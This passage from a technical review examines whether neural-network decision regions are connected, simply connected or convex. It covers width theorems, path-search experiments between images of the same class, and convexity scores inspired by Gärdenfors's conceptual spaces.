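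Full rank matters because the output of a lower-rank layer doesn't change along some direction of its input, which has the same effect as giving the layer an input with fewer dimensions. For example, take two leaky-ReLU units with c = 0.1 that compute σ(x₁ − 1) and σ(−x₁ − 1), neither of which depends on x₂. If a label applies wherever their sum is positive, its region has two separate pieces, x₁ > 1.22 and x₁ < −1.22.

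A small change can give a low-rank matrix full rank. Nguyen and colleagues point out that matrices without full rank are vanishingly rare among all possible matrices, and that the noise of training makes them unlikely in practice. Suppose training adds 0.001x₂ inside both units. The matrix now has full rank, so the theorem guarantees a connected region. But any path between the two sides has to cross the line x₁ = 0, where the sum is positive only if x₂ > 1000. If real inputs lie between −10 and 10, the part of the region within that range is still in two pieces.

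*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) shows more generally that a decision region can be disconnected inside a bounded set of inputs, even with leaky ReLU and layers no wider than the input. Pixel values have fixed limits, so the theorem does not guarantee a path of valid images.

The connecting path sometimes runs through valid-looking images. Nguyen and colleagues made a dataset by rotating a single handwritten "1". Images turned by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction formed the blue class, and nearly upright ones formed the red class. They trained a leaky-ReLU network with 784 input pixels and 784 hidden units until it made no errors on the training images. The blue region had to be connected under the theorem, although the two groups of blue images lay on opposite sides of the red ones.

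To find a connection, they altered a red image slightly so that the network classified it as blue, then drew straight lines to it from a left-leaning and a right-leaning "1". They checked 10,000 points on each line, and the network classified the images as blue with high confidence, including many that looked red. This connection shows that the network was too narrow to keep the two groups apart, and it isn't evidence that they share a feature. One extra hidden unit can be enough to allow separate regions. In a test with two inputs, networks with two hidden units learned only connected regions, while a network with three learned a disconnected one.

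### Regions that extend to infinity

Beise and colleagues proved that if no layer is wider than the input, every separate piece of a decision region is unbounded, meaning that it extends infinitely far in some direction. This holds for ReLU as well as for any continuous, strictly monotonic activation function. The width limit includes the output layer, because a linear layer with two inputs and four labels can produce a bounded, triangular decision region.

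Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, explains the result with a proof about decision boundaries. Suppose that the weight matrices are square and invertible and the activation function is one-to-one. The hidden layers then map different inputs to different activations, and the possible activations form a set that doesn't include its own edge. In the last hidden layer, the boundary is the part of a flat surface that lies inside this set. No input produces the activations at the edge, so as points on the surface approach it, the corresponding inputs grow without bound. Johnson extends the proof to networks with other weights or ReLU activations by approximating them with networks of this kind.

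Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) reached the same conclusion in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* for ReLU networks with a single output and at least two inputs. If no hidden layer is wider than the input, then for any output threshold, the region above the threshold, the region below it and the boundary are each empty or unbounded. With one hidden layer that is one unit wider than the input, a region can have a bounded piece, but for almost all thresholds it has at most one.

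These theorems rule out islands, which are pieces of a region surrounded by the rest of the space. They allow unbounded pieces that are not connected to one another, such as the two pieces of |x| > 1. In a related result, Beise and Dias Da Cruz prove that if a network has a single output, no layer wider than the input, and a continuous, increasing activation function, its highest score on any closed, bounded set of inputs occurs somewhere on the set's edge. The score therefore can't have an isolated peak, and raising the threshold can't create an island.

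Beise and colleagues tested the limit by training ReLU networks to tell points on a sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. They trained each of 24 combinations of input dimension (2, 3, 8 or 20), depth and width 100 times. No network whose layers were only as wide as the input classified every test point correctly, but some networks with layers one unit wider did.

However, networks much narrower than the input classified every training image correctly on three standard sets of images of handwritten characters and clothing, so the limit on width evidently did not matter for these images. Beise and colleagues suggest that the limit might apply instead to the much smaller number of dimensions in which the images vary, but they leave the question open.

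### Why transformers fall outside these theorems

Transformers break several of the conditions. In each layer, the feedforward block after attention expands the activation and then shrinks it, from 768 numbers to 3,072 and back in GPT-2 small. Transformers also commonly use activation functions such as GELU, which decreases over part of its input range.

The residual stream removes the limit even where nothing seems to widen. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, point out that

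|x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x).

The first term is the residual stream itself and the second is what a layer adds to it, so a stream of one number and a single ReLU unit are enough to fold the line of inputs in half. A threshold of 1 after the fold defines one connected region, which corresponds to two separate regions before the fold. A network without a residual stream would need extra units to carry x past the ReLU, which would make the layer wider than its input.

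*ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) demonstrates the difference with a disc in the plane. It compares ordinary networks with two units per hidden layer to residual networks with only one. The ordinary networks could not enclose the disc, as the theorems predict, but the residual networks with two or more hidden layers could.

Attention can also fold the space. The theorems require a fixed linear map followed by a function of each number separately, but attention mixes activations from different positions, with weights that depend on the activations. Ren and Lim compared architectures on two rings linked like those of a chain. They proved that an ordinary network with three units per layer and monotonic activation functions cannot move the rings to opposite sides of a flat boundary, however many layers it has. Skip connections (which add a layer's input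 to its output, as the residual stream does), attention, and non-monotonic activation functions such as GELU each make this possible.

The theorems don't settle whether a trained transformer's regions are connected in layers before the last, where convexity has to be measured. If the regions are connected, something other than these theorems must explain it, perhaps a conjecture based on percolation, the study of when random patches join up into one.

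## Searching for paths between images of the same class

Where the theorems don't establish whether a class's region is connected, researchers can pick two images that a trained classifier labels the same and search for a path between them on which the label never changes. They have found one in almost every case they have tried. However, they have also found such paths from photographs to noise and to pictures of other things, so finding a path is weak evidence that two images share a concept. How straight the path is and how far the network's confidence drops along it can be more informative.

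### Correcting the midpoint

Fawzi and colleagues ran what they believe was the first such search on deep networks. Their algorithm starts from two images, x₁ and x₂, to which the network gives the same label:

1. Compute the midpoint, (x₁ + x₂)/2.
2. If the midpoint has a different label, add the smallest change that gives it the label of x₁ and x₂.
3. Sample points along the two straight segments that join the midpoint to x₁ and x₂.
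4. If every sample has the right label, stop. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on each segment.

The result is a chain of straight segments. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, a later version of the same work, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) report that the distance between neighbouring samples was 1/10,000 of the distance between the two original images. They acknowledge that even this spacing does not formally certify the path. The published algorithm has no rule for stopping if its search fails, so it can find a path but cannot show that none exists.

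The experiments used CaffeNet, an early convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They covered three scenarios, with 1,000 pairs of images in each. In the first, both images were photographs with the same label. In the second, one was an adversarial example, a picture of something else with a small change that makes the network give it the wrong label. In the third, one was random noise altered in the same way. The algorithm found a path for every pair, and the results for three other networks were similar.

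The paths had about ten intermediate points on average and were only 1.0001 times as long as the straight line between the images. If such a path had a single bend in the middle, the bend would be 0.7 per cent of the distance between the images away from the straight line.

These small detours were still necessary, as one straight line between two photographs passed through the regions of four other labels. A random blend of two images from the same region was also in that region about 80 per cent of the time, but blends of five or more usually fell outside it. The regions therefore seem to be connected but not convex.

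Fawzi and colleagues also report a result that may help explain why straight lines work so well. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten classes), they identified 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves most. The network is especially sensitive to changes in these directions. They measured how much of a change lies along them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.64 for adversarial changes and 0.25 for random ones, but only 0.10 for the difference between two images. Moving from one image to another therefore mostly involves changes to which the network is not very sensitive.

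### Chains of lines and elastic bands

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, drew a straight line between every pair of correctly classified ship images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Along 89 per cent of these lines, the network classified every point as a ship. The other pairs could be connected through other ship images by a chain of such unbroken lines. Each image had a direct connection to at least 220 others.

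The chains turn only at existing ship images, so completing them did not require altering any pictures. Having 220 connections per ship does not establish Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's conclusion that the region is star-shaped, which would require one central ship with a direct line to all the others. Their network was also simple. It distinguished only ships from planes, used 200 numbers summarising each image instead of its pixels, and was right 84 per cent of the time. The 89 per cent is not directly comparable with the 80 per cent for ImageNet, because the ImageNet figure comes from networks with 1,000 labels and counts single blends rather than whole lines.

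Gu and Borovykh bent their paths with the nudged elastic band method, which chemists use to find the easiest route from one arrangement of atoms to another. The method looks for the path whose worst point is as good as possible:

p* = arg min over paths p of (max over points z on p of L(z)),

where L is the loss, which is low when the network gives the intended label a high probability. It starts with a row of points on the straight line and moves each of them to reduce the loss. An added spring force keeps neighbouring points roughly equally far apart. Without it, the points could slide towards the two ends and leave a long untested stretch in the middle.

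They used ResNet50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, and tested 25 pairs of images:

| Space | Straight line keeps the label | Only a bent path does | No path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| First hidden layer | 14 | 11 | 0 |
| Last layer | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The result for the last layer was guaranteed, because regions there are always convex. The difference between 19 and 14 could be due to chance in such a small sample. Although a path was found for all 25 pairs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 11 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Gu and Borovykh leave open whether every pair in a class has a path.

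They also trained a second network to turn points in the hidden layers back into pictures. The pictures that the classifier got wrong along the straight line looked much like those it got right along the bent path. The bend was apparently too small to change what the picture showed.

*Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024) instead samples planes through three images of the same class at 2,500 points and counts the separate patches into which the labels divide each plane. The average number of patches fell from layer to layer. The patches may join outside the plane, as with the slice through a horseshoe, so this result concerns how straight the connections are rather than whether they exist.

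### Barriers between real, synthetic and adversarial images

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, set a stricter condition than keeping the label the same. Their loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label, and it must stay below 0.001 along the whole path, which means p must stay above 0.999.

The method takes 1,000 points on the straight line from image A to image C and finds the point B where the loss is highest. An optimiser then changes the pixels of B to reduce the loss. It can move B only at right angles to the line, which stops B from sliding back towards A or C. Penalties discourage large changes and sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels. The new point, B′, gives a path with two segments, from A to B′ and from B′ to C. If the loss is still too high somewhere on a segment, the method repeats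 these steps there.

One round was generally enough for photographs that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified with high confidence. B′ looked almost identical to B, and no pixel differed by more than about 5 per cent of the brightest value in the image. The bent path is the original cross-fade between the photographs plus a faint pattern, which is strongest midway along the path. Vrabel and colleagues note that the method for finding this pattern resembles the usual way of making adversarial examples.

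Connecting a photograph to an adversarial example took more work. They altered a picture of a revolver until the network classified it as a golf ball, and then looked for a path from it to a real golf ball. After one round, the loss was still well above the limit on both segments, and they had to bend each of them again. They then compared 5,000 pairs of ordinary photographs with 5,000 pairs in which one image was adversarial, using only straight lines:

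| Pair | Median highest loss on the line | Equivalent probability of the label | Median rise above the worse endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs | 1.79 | 17% | 0.47 |
| Photograph and adversarial example | 5.99 | 0.25% | 5.30 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because the network was already unsure about some of the photographs. A rise of 0.47 means the probability falls to about 63 per cent of its value at the worse endpoint, and a rise of 5.30 means it falls to 0.5 per cent.

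Vrabel and colleagues used these loss curves to detect adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Their detector was right 94 per cent of the time for one advanced attack but only 70 per cent for a simple one-step attack. They attribute the gap to the advanced attack aiming at a specific wrong label, which produces a more distinct barrier. The barrier therefore depends on how the adversarial image was made, even if a person would see no difference.

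They also tried two synthetic images, each made by starting from noise and adjusting it until GoogLeNet classified it as a golf ball with near-total confidence. One looked a little like a golf ball, and the other was a fine pattern with no recognisable object. A single round of bending connected them with almost no barrier. This pair was easier to connect than the real golf ball and the altered revolver, so ease of connection did not depend on whether both images showed a golf ball.

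Vrabel and colleagues report similar results for an ordinary vision transformer, but not for more recent ones trained with heavy data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and other refinements. The lowest loss these models gave any validation photograph was about 0.05, equivalent to a probability of 95 per cent, so none met the original condition. In a few trials with a looser limit, the team could still connect images, usually with three or more segments.

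### The percolation conjecture

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that these paths come from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and would exist even without training. They conjecture that if a network with random weights gives nearly the same output for two inputs chosen independently of the weights, there is almost certainly a path between them on which the output stays within a small distance δ of that shared value. The probability that no such path exists would shrink exponentially with the number of input dimensions d, roughly as e^(−cδd) for some constant c.

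The argument comes from percolation theory. Suppose each square of a huge chessboard is filled with probability p, independently of the others. If p is small, the filled squares form small, separate clusters. Once p passes a critical value of about 0.59, a connected cluster spans the whole board. A square has four neighbours across its edges, while a cube in d dimensions has 2d neighbours across its faces. When d is large, there are therefore many more ways around a gap, and the critical value falls to roughly 1/d.

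To apply this to a network, Vrabel and colleagues divide the input space into cubes so small that the output hardly changes inside any of them. Two neighbouring cubes connect if their outputs lie in the same narrow range. Suppose each cube lands in that range with probability p, independently of its neighbours. Ignoring constant factors, the chance P that a cube in the range belongs to the giant cluster then satisfies

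P = 1 − e^(−dpP).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If p is 0.01, the chance that an image in the class is cut off from the giant cluster is about e⁻³¹, or less than one in a trillion. On a chessboard with the same p, almost every filled square would be alone or in a tiny group.

The weak point is the assumption that the cubes are independent. Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic because nearby inputs tend to produce similar outputs, so they call their result a conjecture instead of a theorem. They expect this similarity to make connections more likely.

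That does not always follow. If a network's output depends on only one pixel, cubes that differ only in the other pixels match perfectly, but a label can still have two separate regions, as in the |x| example, no matter how many other pixels there are.

A randomly weighted network is unlikely to behave like this, but a trained network may come closer. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, typically only 10 to 15 directions around an image had a significant effect on the last hidden layer. These directions may vary from one image to another, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, far fewer than 3,072 dimensions could matter for percolation.

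Vrabel and colleagues took an untrained ResNet18 and made two synthetic inputs that it gave the same label with near certainty. After two rounds of bending, they had a four-segment path between the inputs that met their usual limit on the loss. This is encouraging, but they used the network's weights to make the inputs, and the conjecture is about inputs chosen independently of the weights.

The conjecture also doesn't explain why paths in trained networks are so nearly straight. Vrabel and colleagues speculate that training favours simple functions, which do not change much between similar inputs. When they followed a network through training, the barriers between synthetic inputs fell at first, then levelled off and varied more.

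### A larger test on newer classifiers

In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) applied the midpoint algorithm to six ImageNet classifiers. These included two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network from 2022. For each of the 1,000 labels in each classifier, they connected four images in a loop. They completed all 6,000 loops, which required 24,000 paths.

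They then asked whether each loop could shrink to a point without leaving the region. A connected region in which every loop can do this is simply connected. A disc is simply connected, but a ring is not, because a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without crossing the hole. In a simply connected region, any path between two images can gradually turn into any other path between them while staying inside the region.

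To test this, Swaminathan and Akgün stretched a mesh of four-sided patches across the loop. Where a patch contained the wrong label, they split it into four and adjusted any new corner with the wrong label. They stopped once each patch either passed a check on a grid of points or was smaller than half a grey level per pixel with the right label at its corners. This worked for all 6,000 loops. In three meshes they examined closely, the largest adjustment to a corner was less than a twentieth of a grey level per pixel, far too small to see.

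They also checked that the method could fail by testing it on an artificial region with a hole. It correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed smaller holes. A finer check of two meshes from the real classifiers found the wrong label at 6 of 8,450 points, all inside patches below the size limit. The result therefore holds only at the resolution of the test.

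Comparing trained and untrained networks is difficult because an untrained network may hardly distinguish between images. Swaminathan and Akgün tried one that gave the same label to all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. To get a variety of labels, they subtracted from each logit its average over the test images.

They filled 877 of 1,520 loops in the adjusted networks, compared with all 2,000 in the trained ones. The other loops reached the subdivision limit, which does not prove that they surround a hole. The difference was larger before any corrections. About 82 per cent of the points in the initial patch between the four images had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7 per cent in the adjusted ones. Training may not explain the whole difference, because subtracting the averages also changed the regions.

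In the ImageNet classifiers, between 6.5 and 41.5 per cent of the initial patches needed no correction, and the three newer architectures had the highest rates. But this measure is sensitive to arbitrary choices. For about one class in five, connecting the same four images in a different order changed whether a correction was needed.

### What a path is evidence of

These searches succeed so reliably partly because a tiny, well-chosen change can make an image classifier give almost any picture almost any label. The midpoint algorithm makes this kind of change whenever a midpoint has the wrong label. In practice the corrected points have connected to one another, though the changes don't guarantee that they will.

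Suppose a classifier used the single label "bat" for both the animal and the sports equipment. A search would very probably find a path between a photograph of one and a photograph of the other, since searches have connected photographs of pumas to noise. It would also find a path between two photographs of the animal. Because the outcome is the same whether or not the images have anything in common, it provides almost no evidence about whether "bat" is one feature or two.

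Even a perfectly straight path can connect images that people would never put in the same class. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, started from a picture of a goose and moved towards a picture of a Scottish terrier while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" high. Let Δ be the difference between the target and the current image, and let g be the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step moves the image by a fraction η of the part of Δ at right angles to g:

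η(Δ − ((Δ·g)/|g|²) g).

A small step of this kind barely changes the confidence, and a slight push against the gradient then makes up for any drop. The final image looked like the terrier, but ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with very high confidence.

Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with five targets from other classes. The final images typically differed from their targets by about two grey levels out of 255. Along the straight lines from the final images back to the original photographs, average confidence in the original label was 96 per cent for ResNet-50 and 94 per cent for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. They conclude that each photograph is the centre of a star-like region, with arms that may reach towards practically every image of every other class.

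They also tried ordinary adversarial examples, made by changing an image of another class until the network gives it the desired label. On the straight line from one of these to a real member of the class, the confidence usually fell almost to zero. Two pictures can therefore both look like a terrier and have the label "goose", while only one of them connects to a real goose in a straight line. The difference comes from how the pictures were made, so a low barrier means little if either endpoint is an altered image.

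Straight lines between unaltered images are more informative when there is a baseline to compare them with. *Neural Expansion* measures how often the label stays the same along a straight line between a test image and training images of the class the network predicts for it. The rate was above 80 per cent on standard datasets but only 17 to 24 per cent for networks trained on random labels. The networks included convolutional networks and vision transformers. Long straight connections therefore depend at least partly on the images in a class having something in common.

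However, the rate was also high for test images that the networks misclassified. If a network mistakes a truck for a ship, straight lines may well connect the truck image to many images of real ships. These lines are evidence of what the network treats alike, but they do not show that it has the same concept of a ship as people do.

The points along the path also matter. The middle of a nearly straight path between two photographs still looks like a double exposure, because the corrections are too small to make it look more natural. Swaminathan and Akgün do not require their points to stay within the range of valid pixel values. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's chains come closest to a path through real images, because every turning point is a real image, but the lines between turning points still consist of blends.

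A better test of the "bat" label would use only unaltered photographs and compare the network's confidence along straight lines between two animals, between two pieces of equipment, and between one of each. If confidence dropped much further on the mixed lines, the network would probably be treating the two kinds of bat differently, even if a bent path could connect them. The lines would have to be drawn in pixel space or in an early layer, not in the last layer.

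## Measuring the convexity of concept regions

The cognitive scientist Gärdenfors had reasons to expect human concepts to form convex regions long before anyone measured convexity in neural networks. A research group has since turned his idea into two convexity scores, and most of the regions they measured were far more convex than expected by chance. But both scores are averages, so a concept region made of several disconnected parts can still score above 90 per cent.

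### Why concepts might be convex

In a conceptual space, each dimension is a way objects can differ, each point is a possible object, and nearby points are similar objects. The space of colours, for example, has the dimensions hue, intensity and brightness. Gärdenfors (2024), in *Applications of Convexity in Semantics for Natural Language*, restates his long-held thesis that a natural concept is a convex region in such a space. The thesis is meant to exclude artificial concepts such as "green before a certain date and blue after it".

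One reason for the thesis is that convexity makes concepts easy to learn. If a child knows two shades called "red" and assumes that red is convex, the child can infer that every shade on the line between them is red too. With a third example, the child can infer the same for every shade in the triangle the three form.

Another reason is that people seem to classify things by comparing them with a typical example, or prototype. Suppose an object x belongs to the concept whose prototype is nearest. It is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q if |x − p|² < |x − q|². The |x|² terms cancel, leaving

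2(q − p)·x < |q|² − |p|².

This is a half-space, one side of a flat boundary. The region for p is the overlap of several half-spaces, so it is convex for the same reason as a label's region in the last layer of a classifier.

Warglien and Gärdenfors (2013), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, argue that convexity also helps people agree on what words mean. Suppose two speakers keep adjusting their understanding of a word in response to each other, and each round of adjustment maps the concept's region continuously into itself. If the region is convex, closed and bounded, at least one point stays fixed, and the speakers can settle on that meaning. A ring may have no such point, because a rotation moves every point on it. The argument supports a condition weaker than convexity, though, because it also works for a crescent, which is a bent disc.

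Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, objects that prototypes also require less than convexity. Suppose an object O is nearer to its prototype P than to any other prototype Q, and A lies between O and P. Then

d(A, Q) ≥ d(O, Q) − d(O, A) > d(O, P) − d(O, A) = d(A, P),

so A belongs to the same concept. This makes the region star-shaped under any measure of distance, but it is convex only under some. If we measure distance by adding up the differences along each axis, the points (1, 8) and (5, 0) are both nearer to a prototype at (0, 0) than to one at (8, 4). Their midpoint, (3, 4), is nearer to the one at (8, 4). Hernández-Conde adds that learning from a few examples works for any concept with a prototype, whatever the shape of its region.

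Gärdenfors, in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, accepts that prototypes alone imply only star-shaped regions. But he argues that convexity is an empirical prediction, and that showing it could be false does not provide a counterexample. Hernández-Conde had suggested swans as a counterexample, since they are black or white but not the greys in between. Gärdenfors answers that colour does not define swans, since we would still call a yellow bird a swan if it were like one in every other way.

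That is plausible for swans, but the prediction becomes hard to refute if its defenders can decide afterwards which dimensions count. Gärdenfors also admits that his prediction about shapes can't be tested directly until someone specifies the space of shapes. Neural networks avoid both problems because their dimensions are fixed and anyone can compute the activations, but testing them tells us about the network's concepts rather than people's.

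### The Euclidean score and the graph score

*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) introduces two scores for the convexity of a label's region at any layer. A later version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025, but the numbers below are from the 2023 version.

The Euclidean score uses pairs of activations from inputs that the network gives the same label. Ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair are passed through the rest of the network. The score is the share of points that get the pair's label, averaged over many pairs.

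The graph score uses only activations of real inputs:

1. Link each activation to its ten nearest neighbours.
2. Pick two activations with the same label and find the shortest route between them along the links, where each link counts as its straight-line length.
3. Record the share of the intermediate stops that have the same label. Two activations with a direct link score 1, and two with no route between them score 0.
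4. Average over many pairs.

The Euclidean score therefore covers the whole activation space, while the graph score depends only on how the activations of real inputs are arranged.

To see how the graph score works, suppose a network labels four images, A, B, C and D, as ships and a fifth, X, as a plane. To keep the graph small, we link each image to its two nearest neighbours instead of ten. The links form a ring with these lengths: A–B 37, B–C 42, C–D 37, D–X 20 and X–A 20.

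| Pair of ships | Shortest route | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | direct | 37 | 1 |
| B and C | direct | 42 | 1 |
| C and D | direct | 37 | 1 |
| A and D | through X | 40 | 0 |
| A and C | through X and D | 77 | 0.5 |
| B and D | through A and X | 77 | 0.5 |

The average is 4/6, or about 0.67. The score is below 1 because some of the shortest routes between ships pass through the plane, even though the chain of ships A–B–C–D connects them all. A low graph score is therefore not enough to show that a region is disconnected.

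The two scores can also disagree. If the activations for "ship" form a crescent around those for "plane", the shortest routes between "ship" activations may follow the crescent and give a high graph score, while many straight lines between them cross the "plane" region and lower the Euclidean score. The Euclidean score is higher if the "ship" activations form two clumps on the same side of a flat boundary, and the nearest activations linking the clumps are "plane" activations on the other side. Every straight line between "ship" activations then keeps the label, but the routes from one clump to the other pass through "plane" activations.

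The Euclidean and graph scores also respond differently to changes in the coordinates. Stretching one axis of the activation space, and compensating for it in the next layer, leaves the network's behaviour and its Euclidean score unchanged, but it can change the graph score by changing which activations are nearest neighbours. Tětková and colleagues prove that rotating the space or scaling all axes equally does not change the graph score.

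### Results for five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues applied both scores to five networks pretrained on unlabelled data. To get labels from a pretrained network, they trained a single linear layer on top of it and left the rest unchanged. They compared this with a fine-tuned version, in which training on the labelled examples also changed the earlier layers.

| Data | Network | Labels | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after |
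|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.13% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Movement recorded at the wrist | ResNet-V2 | 4 | 25.05% | 72.2% | 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9.15% | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5.13% | 60% | 68.9% |
| Images of blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 12.74% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

The table's random-label scores are for the pretrained networks and are close to one divided by the number of labels. All the measured scores were significantly higher. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4 per cent in the pretrained network and 98.9 per cent in the fine-tuned one.

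Random labels are a weak control, however, because a network can score above them just by placing inputs with the same label somewhat closer together than chance, which even raw pixels might do. A network with random weights would be a better comparison. The number of labels also affects the scores, so a lower score for photographs than for wrist movements does not show that concepts are less convex for photographs.

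Both scores generally rose from early layers to later ones. In the pretrained movement network, the Euclidean score was about 80 per cent after the first block of layers and 100 per cent at the end. Part of this rise is automatic, because the regions in the last layer are always convex, and the closer a layer is to the end, the less the remaining layers can bend the straight line. In the pretrained text network, for example, the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half, while the graph score stayed roughly constant throughout.

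The graph score often remained below 100 per cent even in the last layer. For the movement data, Tětková and colleagues suggest that the decision regions may contain several disconnected subregions. This can't be literally true, because the decision regions are convex and a convex region is always connected. But the real activations inside a region may form separate clumps, with activations of other labels on the shortest routes between them. For the newsgroup posts, the researchers suggest that some topics are so closely related that the shortest route between two posts on one topic passes through posts on another.

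Fine-tuning generally raised both scores, as one would expect if training on labels gathers each label's examples together. But the scores before and after fine-tuning are based on different sets of examples, because each network's own predictions define its regions. The pretrained image network misclassified more than half of the photographs, so its "goldfish" region may contain quite different pictures from the fine-tuned network's.

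Tětková and colleagues also tested whether convexity before fine-tuning predicts how well a network later learns a label. They measured learning by recall, the share of a label's examples that the fine-tuned network gets right. The correlation with recall was 0.22 ± 0.06 for the graph score and 0.24 ± 0.06 for the Euclidean score. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, a university news article about the journal version, writes that the more convex the regions, the better the model will learn. In the 2023 data, the relationship is real but weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in recall.

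These correlations don't show that convexity helps learning, either. Some labels may be more distinctive, which would make them both more convex and easier to learn. The correlations also combine all five kinds of data, whose scores are not directly comparable. A stronger test would compare labels within one kind of data and check whether convexity predicts anything that the pretrained network's accuracy does not.

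Some evidence also links convexity to human concepts. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in vision transformers correlated with how well the networks matched data on human behaviour, both before and after fine-tuning.

### What an average can hide

A high average score is compatible with a region in several pieces. Suppose a concept's activations form a main group and a separate island, which contains a fraction q of them. Pairs within the same group score 1, and pairs in different groups score s. The chance that a random pair is split between the two is 2q(1 − q), so the average is

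1 − 2q(1 − q)(1 − s).

The score s can be high even when the concept region consists of separate pieces. If nine of the ten points on a line fall inside the pieces and one falls in the gap between them, s is 0.9.

| Arrangement | Score of a pair in different pieces | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Island with 5% of the activations | 0 | 0.905 |
| Island with 5% of the activations | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Two equal pieces | 0.9 | 0.95 |
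| Five equal pieces | 0.9 | 0.92 |

Even a score of 98.9 per cent for blood cells does not rule out islands. The test used 1,709 images with eight labels, or about 214 per label. If s is 0.9, a label with this score could have an island of about 12 cells. For a medical classifier, these might be the cells of most interest, such as a rare variant that the network represents separately.

A more direct test would remove every activation with a different label from the graph and count the pieces that remain. In the example with four ships, this gives one piece, although the graph score is only 0.67. The count would depend on the number of neighbours, because too few links would split a continuous region. Tětková and colleagues tried 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours and found little difference in the average score, but a count of pieces would probably be more sensitive.

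Scores for individual pairs would also help, because an average of 0.9 could mean that nearly every line leaves the region briefly or that one line in ten lies almost entirely outside it. The second pattern would be a reason to look for a disconnected part of the region.

### Building concepts out of regions

Tětková and colleagues started with labels that people had chosen. Two more recent accounts look for regions in the activations themselves, without using labels.

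Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images and computes an activation for each small patch of an image. They propose that these activations are built from archetypes, extreme points that represent things like "rabbit" or "brown". A convex mixture of archetypes is a weighted average

z₁a₁ + … + zₖaₖ,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The mixtures of three archetypes, for example, fill a triangle. A patch of brown rabbit fur would be a mixture of animals close to "rabbit", plus a mixture of colours close to "brown", plus a mixture of textures close to "fluffy". A concept is then a bounded region around one or more archetypes, rather than a direction that continues for ever.

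The argument for this hypothesis is partly that transformers have the structure it describes. Each attention head (one of several units that move information between patches) outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds up the outputs of its heads. However, these vectors depend on the image, so the architecture alone does not guarantee that the archetypes stay the same from one image to the next.

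Fel and colleagues tested the idea on last-layer activations for patches from ImageNet photographs. Straight lines between two activations quickly moved away from all real activations, while routes through nearest neighbours stayed close to them, as expected, since those routes turn only at real activations. Mixtures of ten archetypes per image also reproduced the activations more accurately than a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 units. This is more surprising because a mixture can never go beyond its archetypes. However, the archetypes could differ for each image, while the autoencoder used the same dictionary for all of them.

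Fel and colleagues call these results compatible evidence, not proof. They did not test whether the points between two archetypes keep a concept or express an intermediate one, so their results don't show that concept regions are convex.

Fel and colleagues also prove that the same set of activations can usually be written as a sum of convex shapes in more than one way, which makes features hard to count under their account. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments. If activations filled a hexagon, we could not tell from their shape whether the network was combining two concepts with three archetypes each or three concepts with two archetypes each. They suggest looking at attention weights and earlier layers to decide.

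Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe language-model activations as a collection of Gaussian regions, clouds of points that are densest at the centre. They write an activation x in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the region's centre and Wₖ contains ten directions in which activations in that region tend to vary. The ten numbers in z specify how far x has moved in each direction. They fitted models with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each fit.

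Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Many concepts seemed to spread over several neighbouring regions. For example, the regions for happiness and surprise were part of a larger neighbourhood for emotions. To measure this, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions and asked a language model whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. For 61 per cent of the regions, at least one neighbour did, and for 20 per cent, all three did.

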